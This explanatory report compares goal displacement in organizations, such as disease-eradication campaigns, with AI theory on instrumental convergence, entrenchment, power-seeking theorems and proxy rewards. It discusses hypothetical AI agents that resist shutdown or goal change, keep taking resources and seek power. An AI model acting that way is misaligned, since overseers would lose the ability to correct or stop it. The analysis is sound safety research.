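# When Instrumental Goals Outlive the Terminal Goal: Evidence from Organizations and AI Agents

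## Terminal goals, instrumental goals and goal displacement

An instrumental goal is one that a person, an organization or an AI agent (a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) pursues only because it helps achieve something else. Charities raise money to cure diseases, and campaigns court politicians to change laws. Sometimes the further aim goes away while the money and influence remain. Freedom to Marry, the American campaign for same-sex marriage, closed within a year of its victory at the Supreme Court in June 2015. President Franklin Roosevelt set up the March of Dimes in 1938 to fight polio. It won that fight after two decades, as Engage Journal's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* describes, and took up birth defects instead of closing. This report is about what happens to instrumental goals, in organizations and in AI agents, once the aim they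 served is gone.

### Means and ends

A terminal goal, which some authors call a "final goal" or "supergoal", is one that an agent or organization pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal, or subgoal, is one it pursues only because doing so helps it reach another goal. The wiki article *Instrumental convergence* explains the difference with plane tickets. Passengers buy tickets because they want to be somewhere else and expect the ticket to get them there. If a traveler's meeting is canceled, they stop wanting the ticket. A naive observer who notices that practically everyone on an airplane has a ticket might wrongly conclude that passengers have a drive to buy tickets.

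If B is worth having only because it leads to A, then B has value only while A is worth having and B still leads to it. If either condition fails, a consistent agent has no reason to keep pursuing B. By default, then, an agent should drop an instrumental goal once the terminal goal it served is gone, and any case where the instrumental goal persists needs an explanation.

The question has drawn attention in AI research because of the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different terminal goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example in the *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a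 robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play chess once it is switched off, so any action that lets someone switch it off scores very badly against that goal. The robot will therefore try to prevent being switched off, even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its name and its usual wording. Some instrumental values are convergent, in the sense that attaining them would raise the chance of realizing the agent's goal for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations; many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. As the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow observes, Bostrom asks for humility about what a superintelligent machine would want but not about how it would go about getting it. Bostrom discusses five categories:

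- self-preservation, because an agent that is still around later can still work for its goal;
- goal-content integrity, which means keeping its present terminal goals, because a future self with other goals would work for those;
- cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning makes for better decisions;
- technological perfection, meaning more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values;
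- resource acquisition, because matter, energy and computing power are useful for nearly any project.

Omohundro's list is much the same, but it also includes drives to make one's own goals explicit and to prevent corruption of the mechanism that measures success.

Both versions have conditions attached, and the conditions matter a good deal here. *Instrumental convergence* treats the thesis as a claim about defaults: a strategy counts as convergent if, say, nine in ten possible goals would recommend it, which leaves room for goals that do not. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation begins from a goal that "extends some way into the future". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, had already pointed out what follows when the goal does not. The usual convergent subgoals presuppose a terminal goal that needs constant tending, or at least benefits from it.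 Suppose instead that an agent has what Yudkowsky calls a once-off goal, one that no later event can undo. After the agent fulfills it, its own continued existence is worth nothing to it. (A mind whose goal is to end itself would not form the survival subgoal in the first place.)

Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug like hunger. Filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, since it averts trouble that would interfere with most of their other goals, but nobody would say the typical adult has a drive to file taxes. If an AI system's convergent subgoals are like filing taxes, the system should drop them once they no longer serve their purpose. Bostrom's argument for goal-content integrity fits this reading because it applies only to final goals, and he expects an intelligent agent to routinely want to change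 its subgoals as it learns more. If the subgoals are more like hunger, they could long outlast their purpose. Instrumental convergence alone does not determine which kind a given system will have.

### Goal displacement and the "subgoal stomp"

Sociologists wrote about goal displacement well before anyone applied the idea to machines. In goal displacement, people come to pursue a means as an end, at the expense of the original goal. Robert Merton, in *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938), described groups in which activities "originally conceived as instrumental are transmuted into ends in themselves". An essay in Merton's *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957) explains how this happens in bureaucracies. A bureaucracy needs officials who behave reliably, so it cultivates strong feelings about duty and correct procedure. It makes these feelings stronger than the work requires, as an engineer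 overbuilds the supports of a bridge. Officials then become attached to the rules rather than the organization's aims, and "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". Careers that reward seniority and conformity strengthen the effect.

Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials held that Balchen could not yet become a citizen because the Antarctic expedition had interrupted the five years of continuous residence that the law required. Merton reads this as rule-worship. But the naturalization bureau said that counting the expedition's base as American soil would have meant ruling on an international question over which it had no authority, so the officials may have been following the rule for the sake of what it protects. Merton got the anecdote secondhand from a newspaper, and it is more useful as an illustration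 of goal displacement than as evidence for it.

Merton knew that the idea had older names, among them Wilhelm Wundt's "heterogony of ends" and, in psychology, Gordon Allport's "functional autonomy of motives". The dictionary entry *goals-displacement* credits the first observation to Robert Michels, who studied the German Social Democratic Party, and defines the term more loosely, as an organization's replacement of its founding goals with other goals, often ones that serve its employees. By that definition, the March of Dimes displaced its goal when it turned to birth defects. It is more useful to distinguish goal displacement from goal succession, in which an organization deliberately adopts a new goal after its old one is achieved or becomes obsolete. Goal displacement involves no such decision and does not require the old goal to have been achieved. In Merton's account, the rules crowd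 out the purpose while the purpose is still relevant. An organization may have displaced its goal years before achieving it, but this becomes apparent only when the goal is achieved.

The nearest equivalent in writing about AI is the "subgoal stomp", Yudkowsky's term for a subgoal that overrides the supergoal it was supposed to serve. In his scenario, someone asks an AI system to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, and the system converts all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone, including those who wanted the proof.

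Yudkowsky sees two main ways to arrive there. In one, the system has the right supergoal but looks too short a distance ahead, and so fails to notice that the subgoal is wrecking it. Later writers describe this form more broadly, as any fault through which a subgoal comes to replace the supergoal. Yudkowsky's own text has cases closer to that description under the heading of lesser stomps: a subgoal that stays in force because news of a change higher up has not reached it, and habituation, where shortcuts for doing something pile up until the system does it when there is no point. (A programmer asks for the time between six and seven every evening for eight weeks. Then one evening the question comes at 7:13, and the system answers "six-thirteen".)

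The other way is for the designer to give the machine, as its supergoal, something that is only a subgoal for the designer. The designer wanted the proof for some reason and within some limits, but the machine is given neither. This second form resembles goal displacement only when one looks at designer and machine together, because the machine's own terminal goal hasn't changed. If the designer's real purpose lapses, the machine still pursues its goal exactly as specified. A founder can make the same mistake with a charity by writing "raise money for polio research" into the charter when the point was to end polio.

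Yudkowsky was not very worried about the first form. He argued that a system that understands its own goals will regard habituation as an error and try to prevent it. Designers can also have the system record which subgoal each shortcut serves, so that it drops the shortcut when it drops the subgoal. Finally, he expected harmless mistakes to show up in the laboratory long before a catastrophic one. All three arguments assume an architecture with explicit links from subgoals to supergoals. He set neural networks aside, remarking that positive feedback might wipe out entire systems of thought in them, though not in the design he had in mind. Today's language models are neural networks, so applying his arguments to them requires further justification.

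### How a terminal goal lapses, and what can follow

Programmers of software agents distinguish achievement goals, which an agent drops once it reaches some state, from maintenance goals, which require it to keep a condition true indefinitely. A Mars rover finishes an experiment when it has collected the data, but it always needs enough charge to return to base. Goals that can end may do so in different ways. Suppose the residents of a town form an association to get a bridge built. The goal is achieved when the bridge opens. It becomes impossible if, for instance, surveyors find that the riverbed can't support a bridge. The residents can also withdraw the goal by voting that they no longer want a bridge.

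Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque published the standard logical theory of intention in 1990. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, by Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, restates its definition of a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal that *p* when it has chosen that *p* come true later, believes that *p* is not yet true, and will not give up the choice before it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* never will be. Because the condition depends on belief, an agent stays committed if it doesn't know that it has succeeded or that its goal is impossible. Some early agent languages stored a goal only as a procedure to run, with no record of the state the procedure was meant to bring about, so a program of that kind cannot check whether its goal is already achieved or out of reach.

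As stated, the definition does not cover withdrawal, which is a difficult case. If the residents vote against the bridge, the association loses its mandate, but members who wanted a bridge for its own sake still want it. Similarly, an instruction to stop ends an AI agent's task only if the task was a subgoal of doing what the operator asks. If the agent holds the task as a terminal goal, the instruction is an attempt to change that goal, and Bostrom's argument for goal-content integrity predicts that the agent will resist.

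Suppose an association was formed to get a bridge built, and the bridge opens. The association can close by paying its debts, finding its clerk another job, giving the remaining money to the library and dissolving. If it plans these steps, the process is called a wind-down. It can also protect the bridge by keeping a reserve and a lawyer in case the county tries to demolish it. This becomes entrenchment if the association keeps spending to make a success it has already achieved more certain. It can vote to campaign for a school, which is goal succession. Or it can keep holding its annual fundraising dinner because raising funds has become its purpose, even if the speeches at the dinner claim otherwise. This is goal displacement.

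Yudkowsky asked what a programmed mind would do in the same position and got a slightly different list. Once a one-time goal is fulfilled, every available action has zero desirability, so a procedure that picks the most desirable action has no basis for choosing. The system might stop acting, lock onto one or more leftover subgoals, or act at random in "the motivational equivalent of an epileptic fit". Stopping corresponds to closing, and locking onto a subgoal corresponds to displacement. He thought that a leftover subgoal could survive only if the processes that normally clear out obsolete ones had broken down. Guarding is missing because he defined the goal so that nothing could undo it, and succession is missing because nothing in the system supplies a new goal. Without the first assumption, guarding returns. For example, Bostrom's agent that wants only 32 paperclips can make them and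 then keep using spare resources to check that there really are 32.

Two years later, the bridge association's accounts will show income, a paid clerk and a healthy balance whether it is guarding the bridge, working for the school or existing for the dinner. Because of instrumental convergence, money, staff and continued existence help with almost any goal, so their presence is very weak evidence of which goal they now serve, or whether they serve one at all. Inferring that an organization has come to value survival because it has survived repeats the mistake about the plane tickets.

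The distinction matters for AI because an agent that keeps its access and keeps running after its task is over might be checking its work, following a new instruction, or treating its own operation as an end. When it will stop depends on which of these it is doing, and an evaluator who records only that it kept running cannot tell which.

An association's response to changed circumstances gives more evidence of its goal. If the county signs a binding guarantee never to touch the bridge, an association that was guarding it should release the lawyer and spend the reserve. One that has moved on to the school will spend its money, or even dissolve, when that would serve the school better. If displacement has occurred, the association will respond little to either the guarantee or the school's needs, and will hold the dinner even in a year when the dinner loses money. Real cases are harder to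 classify, since a board may choose a new cause partly to keep its staff employed, and a public statement of purpose is easy to make.

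## Carrying on because success is never certain

In decision theory, the standard ideal agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. No organization behaves this way, and no AI system does so exactly, but the ideal is a useful baseline. If even an ideal agent would keep its instrumental goals after succeeding, then an observer who sees a charity or a program do the same cannot conclude that it has lost track of its purpose.

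### Worth on loan

For an ideal agent, a subgoal B that serves a terminal goal A is worth

*(probability of A with B − probability of A without B) × value of A.*

This is zero for every kind of lapse. If the agent has achieved A and nothing can undo it, both probabilities are 1, so their difference is 0. If A has become impossible, both probabilities are 0, and so is their difference. If the agent no longer values A, the last term is 0 whatever the probabilities are.

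In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue that the terminal goal also limits how an agent pursues a subgoal. They imagine a cook whose only goal is to bake one chocolate cake, and who has run out of cocoa powder. On the way to buy some, the cook will avoid smashing the eggs or wrecking the oven, without needing a separate rule, because the cake requires both. A chef whose terminal goal is a restaurant's success has to be more careful still, because tomorrow's customers might order anything and the other chefs need to find the eggs. Clean plates, counter space and money help with almost every dish, so this chef has reason to keep them free for colleagues, whereas a cook who wanted only the cake might take them all.

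Wentworth and Lorell propose building AI systems whose goals are all of this considerate kind, with no terminal goal at the top. They think such systems would be "corrigible", meaning that they would let people correct them and shut them down. Max Harms replied that the other chefs are working toward the same end, and that agents who know they share an end will coordinate anyway. Harms also expected an agent with no terminal goal to turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. One reply in the discussion of the post was that the agent would build these only where they did not interfere with other subgoals. Another commenter objected that the argument fails in law enforcement and war, where the aim is to interfere with the other side's subgoals. That objection seems right, and it limits the proposal a good deal.

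In the cake example, the cook cares about the oven only as a means of baking the cake, so once the cake is done, the cook no longer cares whether the oven melts. Similarly, an ideal agent that has finished its goal will not try to keep its resources, but it has no reason to hand them over in good condition either. It will pay its debts and pass on its assets only if an orderly wind-down would serve some further goal.

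Removing an agent's terminal goal doesn't help it stop. One commenter pictured goals as a graph with arrows running from means to ends. If no goal is terminal, the arrows must eventually form a loop, so the agent wants A for the sake of B and B for the sake of A, and no outcome would count as finishing.

### Keeping the goal itself

Bostrom's idea of goal-content integrity is that the reasoning that leads an agent to drop subgoals when they stop being useful should also lead it to protect its terminal goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) repeats the usual example of a paperclip maximizer that resists anyone who tries to make it want as few paperclips as possible, because the change would probably lead to fewer paperclips.

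Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She paints on the first day but doesn't press the button. On the second day she stops painting, but by then she no longer has the goal. On their view, she never fails to take the means to an end she has at the time. They claim only that an agent that dropped its goal would not be making an instrumental mistake, and do not predict that agents will do so.

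A critic in the debate over *A timing problem* argued that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall then, and she chooses something that will prevent it. For the ideal agent described above, the critic has the better case, because that agent scores the whole future by the goal it has now. An agent could instead score each future day by the goal it will have that day. Such an agent would not defend its present goal, but it would want to give itself goals that are very easy to satisfy. So goal preservation depends on how an agent evaluates the future, and Southan and colleagues are right that it requires an extra assumption. Bostrom meant the thesis to cover intelligent agents in general, including ones very unlike people.

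Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an agent that would give up its present goal even though it judges the future by that goal. The agent wants to press a left-hand button as often as possible. Pressing the left-hand button changes its goal to pressing the right-hand one, and pressing the right-hand button changes its goal to pressing the left-hand one. Changing its goal is therefore the best way to serve it. Gallow also finds that agents with randomly chosen desires lean toward keeping those desires unchanged, but later explained that this is different from wanting to retain them. An agent that dies has not retained its desires, even though nobody has changed them, so the finding doesn't show that such agents lean toward self-preservation.

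For an ideal agent, keeping its current goal is itself a means to that goal, so the same formula determines how hard it would resist a new one. An agent in the middle of its work has a lot to lose if someone changes its goal. After achieving the goal, it would be indifferent to a new one if it were certain that its success was permanent. But a careful agent is never quite certain of that, so it still has some reason to resist.

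### Entrenchment

That doubt is what drives entrenchment, which Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, derive from three assumptions:

- the agent maximizes expected utility;
- the agent is "regular", meaning that it gives some positive probability to every event that could possibly happen;
- the agent assigns utility only to reaching at least its goal, such as making at least a thousand paperclips.

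An agent like this makes its thousand paperclips, then makes more in case it miscounted or its camera is faulty. At a million paperclips, it is 99.999% confident that it has succeeded, but it still has a reason to gather more information and look for other ways to raise its confidence. Goldstein and Robinson expect this to drain resources until the agent is competing with humanity. The idea goes back to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), where the goal is at least a million paperclips and the agent never assigns zero probability to having fallen short.

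Whether the agent really carries on depends on costs. Another check is worth making while

*gain in probability of success × value of success > cost of the check.*

Counting paperclips does not create any, so a count raises the chance of success only if the agent would make up any shortfall it found. Suppose success adds 1,000 to the agent's utility and each check subtracts 0.01. A check is then worth making only if it raises the probability of success by more than 0.01 ÷ 1,000, or 0.00001. At 99.999% confidence, the remaining doubt is exactly 0.00001, so a check that was certain to find any shortfall and lead to its repair would only break even. The agent has no reason to make a less reliable check.

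Suppose an agent starts with a 1% chance of having failed, and each check catches half of the remaining failures. The first check gains 0.005, the second 0.0025, and so on. If the agent stops when the next check would gain less than 0.00001, it makes nine checks.

| Value of success | Cost per check | Stops when the gain is below | Checks made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.00000001 | 19 |
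| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00000001 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 0 | never | no limit |

Making success a thousand times more valuable adds only ten checks. If each check uses up even a little of what the agent values, the process ends fairly soon, provided that checks stay this effective and the loss stays this small. If checking uses up nothing the agent values, as Goldstein and Robinson's assumptions imply, the process never ends. An agent that values only having its paperclips does not mind using up steel, electricity or other people's land, and once it has made the paperclips it has no other use for those resources. It therefore loses nothing by checking unless the checking might damage the paperclips.

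Tarsney cites a theorem that I. J. Good published in the 1960s, which says that free information never has negative value for an expected utility maximizer. Its value can be zero, however, if no possible result of a check would change what the agent does. Endless checking therefore also requires an endless supply of checks that might change the agent's actions. A regular agent can usually think of another one, since it cannot rule out that its camera, its memory or its understanding of the word "paperclip" is at fault.

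### Proposed cures

Asking for exactly a thousand paperclips is an obvious but partial fix. It gives the agent a reason to stop making paperclips, because a surplus would lower its chance of success. But as Goldstein and Robinson concede, the agent can still keep recounting them to be more certain there are exactly a thousand.

Goals with deadlines are less prone to this problem. If the goal is to make a thousand paperclips before the end of the year, nothing the agent does the following January can affect whether it succeeded. Goldstein and Robinson think that goals of this kind may be particularly resistant to entrenchment, except in an agent that is unsure what time it is. A regular agent is always slightly unsure. Suppose it assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to its clock being wrong and the deadline still being ahead, and 1 in 100,000 to being short of paperclips. A perfect check then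 raises the probability of success by at most 1 in 100 million, which is worth 0.00001 if success is worth 1,000. A loss of 0.01 from checking would easily outweigh that gain, but a loss of zero would not. The deadline also doesn't restrain the agent in December, before it has passed.

A designer could instead subtract something from the agent's utility for each unit of effort, including effort spent on checking. But effort is hard to measure. An agent penalized for its own electricity use could get another system to do the checking, so the penalty would have to cover that too. Asking the agent to settle for "good enough" has a similar weakness. Bostrom pointed out that an agent that needs only a 95% chance of success has no particular reason to choose a modest plan, because an extravagant plan also meets that threshold.

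Other goals can supply the cost more naturally. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the point that if self-preservation helps with one of an agent's goals, it doesn't follow that it helps with the agent's goals taken together. The same is true of checking. An agent that wants paperclips and also wants people to keep their farmland pays a price for each new warehouse. Most organizations are in this position whether they like it or not, since their donors and governments have other things to pay for. (A terminal goal of being shut down may escape entrenchment for another reason, which is that an agent that has achieved it can't go on checking.)

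### Smallpox and polio

Disease eradication is the closest organizational parallel to the paperclip case. The goal is a state of the world that nobody can observe directly, and wrongly concluding that it had been reached would do serious harm.

Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Merca, Somalia, caught the last naturally occurring case of smallpox in October 1977. The World Health Organization (WHO) kept searching because it required at least two years without a case, under surveillance good enough to have found one, before it would certify a country as free of the disease. Teams went house to house in the Horn of Africa, and in 1978 WHO offered $1,000 to anyone who reported a confirmed case. That same year, Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught the disease and died. The searches in Somalia could not have prevented her infection.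 A global commission certified eradication in December 1979, and the World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980.

Then most of the work stopped. Over the next few years countries ended routine vaccination, and laboratories destroyed their virus stocks or handed them over until only two official collections remained, one in the United States and one in Russia. The campaign had cost about $300 million since 1967, so two more years of searching were a small expense compared with the risk of stopping vaccination too early. WHO kept a reserve of vaccine but later reduced it. Richard Preston reported in the *New Yorker* in 1999 that a WHO panel had recommended destroying most of ten million doses in 1990, which saved about $25,000 a year in storage. An organization that valued its programme for its own sake would be unlikely to have done this, whether or not it was wise.

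The campaign to eradicate polio is harder to finish. Nearly everyone who caught smallpox developed a visible rash, but only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis, so a year without cases is much weaker evidence that the virus is gone. The oral vaccine also contains a live, weakened virus that can regain the ability to paralyze as it spreads among poorly vaccinated people. Using the vaccine forever would therefore undermine eradication, much as surplus paperclips undermine the goal of having exactly a thousand.

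The Global Polio Eradication Initiative, the partnership that runs the campaign, planned for this in its 2018 *Post-Certification Strategy*, which covers the ten years after certification. Countries would stop using the oral vaccine about a year after certification but keep using an injected vaccine that contains no live virus. Laboratories would secure or destroy their samples, and surveillance teams would keep looking for outbreaks. When the partnership extended its main strategy in 2024, it aimed to certify that wild polio had been eradicated by the end of 2027 and that outbreaks from the type 2 vaccine virus had stopped by the end of 2029. It budgeted $6.9 billion for 2022 to 2029.

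A commission declared wild type 2 poliovirus eradicated in 2015, sixteen years after the last natural case. In spring 2016 countries removed type 2 from the oral vaccine, a rehearsal for withdrawing the vaccine entirely. Vaccine-derived type 2 outbreaks have since paralyzed more than 3,000 children, and the response has cost more than a billion dollars. The planners had underestimated the risk, but someone who saw only the budget might have suspected that the organization was reluctant to shut down.

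### Telling entrenchment from goal displacement

An eradication programme will ask for money after the last case whether it is guarding its success or has come to exist for its own sake. An observer can use the inequality to look for a difference. If the programme is guarding its success, effort should fall as doubt falls or as checks become more expensive, and should move to wherever failure is now most likely, as WHO's attention moved from villages to laboratories. If displacement has occurred, effort should rise and fall with income and the number of staff, and repeated reassuring results should have little effect on it. A stopping rule that the organization announces beforehand and then keeps, like the two-year rule for smallpox, is good evidence that it is guarding its success.

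This test has two problems. The people who estimate the remaining doubt often have jobs that depend on it, and they can always find some new danger to study. The test also assumes that checking uses resources. An ideal agent that can check without using any will not slow down as its doubts shrink, so from outside it looks like an agent that simply likes counting paperclips. To tell them apart, an evaluator would have to offer a trade, such as sealing the paperclips in a vault in return for the agent's factory. An entrenched agent should accept as long as the vault makes success more certain than the factory does, while an agent for which the factory has become the goal should refuse.

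### The power-seeking theorems

Entrenchment concerns an agent with one limited goal, whereas in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) set out to prove something about most goals. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates their results in simpler form.

Their agent moves among a finite number of states. Each state pays a reward, and later rewards count for less than earlier ones. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the greatest total reward. Suppose a patient agent has two options. It can switch itself off, in which case it stays off forever, or it can walk into a room and then settle in corner A or corner B. Give the three final states rewards of 1, 2 and 3. There are six ways to hand these out:

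| Off | Corner A | Corner B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | switch off |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | switch off |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | enter the room |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | enter the room |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | enter the room |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | enter the room |

The room is the better choice under four of the six reward functions, because either of its two corners could be the best state. With ten corners, it would be the better choice under ten in eleven. Turner and colleagues define a state's power as the best the agent can do from that state, averaged over reward functions, then rescaled and excluding the reward for the state itself. In this example, being off has a power of 2, and standing at the entrance to the room has a power of 2⅔.

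The general theorem compares two states, X and Y, where the futures reachable from X include a relabeled copy of those reachable from Y. Whatever probabilities we assign to the possible reward functions, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards make X more powerful than Y as make Y more powerful than X. Turner and colleagues prove the same about which action is optimal, if the two actions lead to separate regions. Programmers often represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid it. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

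These theorems don't predict what an agent will do when its goal is finished beyond doubt. If every state the agent can still reach has the same value to it, all six rows of the table become identical and none favors the room. Tarsney, who proves related results for a different class of decisions, explicitly excludes this case. The proofs assume zero probability that a randomly generated agent values all outcomes equally, on the ground that such an agent in effect has no final goals.

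Even slight doubt about whether its goal is finished can give an agent a reason to keep taking resources. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) discusses a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which the universe consists of regions, and the agent cares about only some of them. The agent will strip a region it doesn't care about whenever this yields at least as many resources as it uses and lets the agent do better elsewhere. An agent that is certain its goal is finished has no reason to do this, because it can't do better anywhere. But an agent that is 99.999% sure can still do very slightly better, which is reason enough to strip the region if doing so uses no more resources than it yields.

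Thorstad objects to predicting an agent's behavior from a count of reward functions. An agent with the rewards in the first row of the table will switch itself off, even though most rearrangements of its rewards would favor the room. The count matters only if training could easily have produced those other rewards. Thorstad compares a person deciding whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. Harm isn't likely just because there are many more ways to harm her than to help her.

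The count also depends on how one divides outcomes into states. Thorstad replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland has ten final states and the room still has two, the best state is in Dreamland for ten reward functions in twelve. Perhaps agents would go there, which would give designers an easy way to make them safe. More likely, a sophisticated agent would notice that these states are much alike and value them about equally, but then it was a mistake to count states. The mathematics is still correct about what it counts, but this is a serious problem for anyone who reads the fractions as probabilities.

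Gallow works with probabilities, drawing an agent's desires at random and asking what it would be rational for the agent to choose. In a single choice between two options, each is equally likely to be the rational choice. With three or more, the agent is slightly more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. In one illustration, the probabilities are 38%, 33% and 29%. When one choice leads to another, the agent is also more likely to choose options that leave it more choices later, which fits with Turner's result. Gallow finds no bias toward survival or resources as such. A novel and disruptive agent might even leave more to chance by staying alive. Gallow adds that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people with their plans, but few try to become one.

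Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis. By doing nothing, an agent that survives can usually get whatever would have happened without it, so survival seldom removes options and normally adds some. But Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are three possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and face even odds on the other two. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. If only one outcome is unacceptable to the agent, the first option guarantees success, while the second succeeds with probability 4/5. If only one outcome is acceptable, the first option succeeds with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 3/5, so the agent should choose the second.

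An agent that has probably achieved its goal is easily pleased, because nearly every future suits it. It wants power as protection against the few in which it turns out to have failed. Tarsney expects near-absolute power to tempt most ideal agents unless their prospects without it are already very good or they would have to give up a great deal to get it. If the agent is 99.999% confident that it has succeeded and values success at 1,000, its expected value is already 999.99, and power could add at most 0.01. A bid for power with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the paperclips would not be worth making. The risk of being caught and shut down would not deter the agent in the same way, because the paperclips would still exist.

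## Rewarding the means until they become the goal

An entrenched agent keeps its instrumental goals because it still wants its terminal goal and isn't quite sure it has reached it. In goal displacement, the means has replaced the terminal goal, which needs a different explanation. The best-known one comes from Merton's 1940 essay "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality". Bureaucracies need reliable officials, so they instill a devotion to the rules that turns the rules into ends in themselves. Officials then adapt badly to cases the rule-makers did not foresee, so the habits that make the bureaucracy efficient in general make it inefficient in those cases.

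Suppose the bridge association requires two signatures on every check to prevent theft. The treasurer enforces this rule for twenty years, until it becomes a point of honor. Then a flood loosens one of the piers while the other signatory is abroad, and the treasurer refuses to pay for emergency repairs. The rule was good, and it worked because the treasurer was strict about it.

Merton calls this "trained incapacity," a phrase he borrows from Thorstein Veblen, and illustrates it with an example from Kenneth Burke. A farmer can train chickens to come for food when a bell rings, and later ring the same bell to gather them for slaughter. The chickens had learned correctly, but the situation changed in a way they did not recognize.

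Another explanation is that officials defend the rules because they benefit from them. Merton accepts that this is partly true, because staff depend on their organizations for a living, but he thinks pride of craft may matter more. He notes that even pickpockets delight in mastering the difficult left front trouser pocket despite the extra risk. An official who is only protecting a salary should give up the old procedure in return for an equally good job, while one who takes pride in the procedure should still object.

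Merton's evidence is a handful of anecdotes, and he never measures how often officials come to treat rules as ends. But his account suggests why they might. A supervisor can see every day whether an official followed the rules, but only occasionally whether following them did any good, so officials earn praise and promotion for following rules. Machine-learning researchers have studied a simple version of this situation, in which they can calculate how much reward for the means is too much.

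### Reward and value

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called a reward after each step and learns to act in ways that collect more of it. The *reward* of a state is how good it is to be in that state, apart from what follows. Its *value* is the total reward the agent can expect from there onward if it acts as well as possible. For example, waiting outside a dentist's office with a toothache has low reward because it hurts, but high value because treatment should soon relieve the pain.

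People's choices reflect both reward and value. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, in which case the assistant should cook them more often, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case it should look for a healthier ice cream. An assistant that always assumes she likes vegetables mistakes value for reward.

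Reward-value conflation is this mistake in a reward function. Designers rarely have the true reward function, which expresses what people want for its own sake, so they train the agent on a substitute, or proxy. The proxy conflates reward and value if

*proxy reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value*

for some β greater than 0 and no greater than 1. Marklund and colleagues call β the degree of conflation. They also allow the designer to multiply the whole proxy by a positive number or add a constant to it, since neither affects which behavior scores best.

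Marklund and colleagues constructed an example in which a little conflation is disastrous, even though it might seem harmless or useful because it rewards an agent for reaching positions that people consider promising.

### Three states

The agent is always in one of three states, and at each step it can try to move or stay where it is. In the common state it earns nothing, and an attempt to move succeeds only with a small probability ε. Success takes it to the instrumental state, where it receives a reward of −1 per step. From there it can move directly to the terminal state, where it earns a large reward M and then returns to the common state. Performance is the average true reward per step over the long run.

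Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always tries to move spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the instrumental state and one in the terminal state. It earns a reward of 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 a step, and no policy does better. The worst policy is to reach the instrumental state and stay there forever, earning −1 a step.

| State | True reward | Value, relative to the common state | A proxy reward |
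|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 97.06 | 5 |
| Terminal | 100 | 99.03 | 100 |

The instrumental state has the lowest reward but almost as much value as the terminal state, because an agent there has finished the long wait and is one step from earning 100.

The proxy in the last column matches the true reward except that it gives a reward of 5 for the instrumental state. An agent trained on this proxy gets 105 every 102 steps by going around the cycle, or about 1.03 a step. Staying in the instrumental state gets it 5 a step, so an agent that maximizes the proxy stays there, and its true reward is −1 a step.

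A much smaller error is enough. If the proxy reward for the instrumental state is *x*, staying there yields *x* per step and the cycle yields (*x* + 100) ÷ 102. These are equal when 101*x* = 100, so the agent switches at a proxy reward of about 0.99, less than 1% of the reward for the terminal state. Under the definition, this is a degree of conflation of about 0.02. The change is also abrupt, so a designer who tested the agent just below the threshold would see nothing wrong. At a proxy reward of 0.98, the policy that maximizes the proxy also maximizes the true reward, but at 1.00 it yields the least true reward of any policy.

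The threshold depends on how long the agent has to wait before it can reach the terminal state again:

| Average wait in the common state | Best true average | Proxy reward above which staying wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 24.75 | 33.33 |
| 10 steps | 8.25 | 9.09 |
| 100 steps | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.10 | 0.10 |

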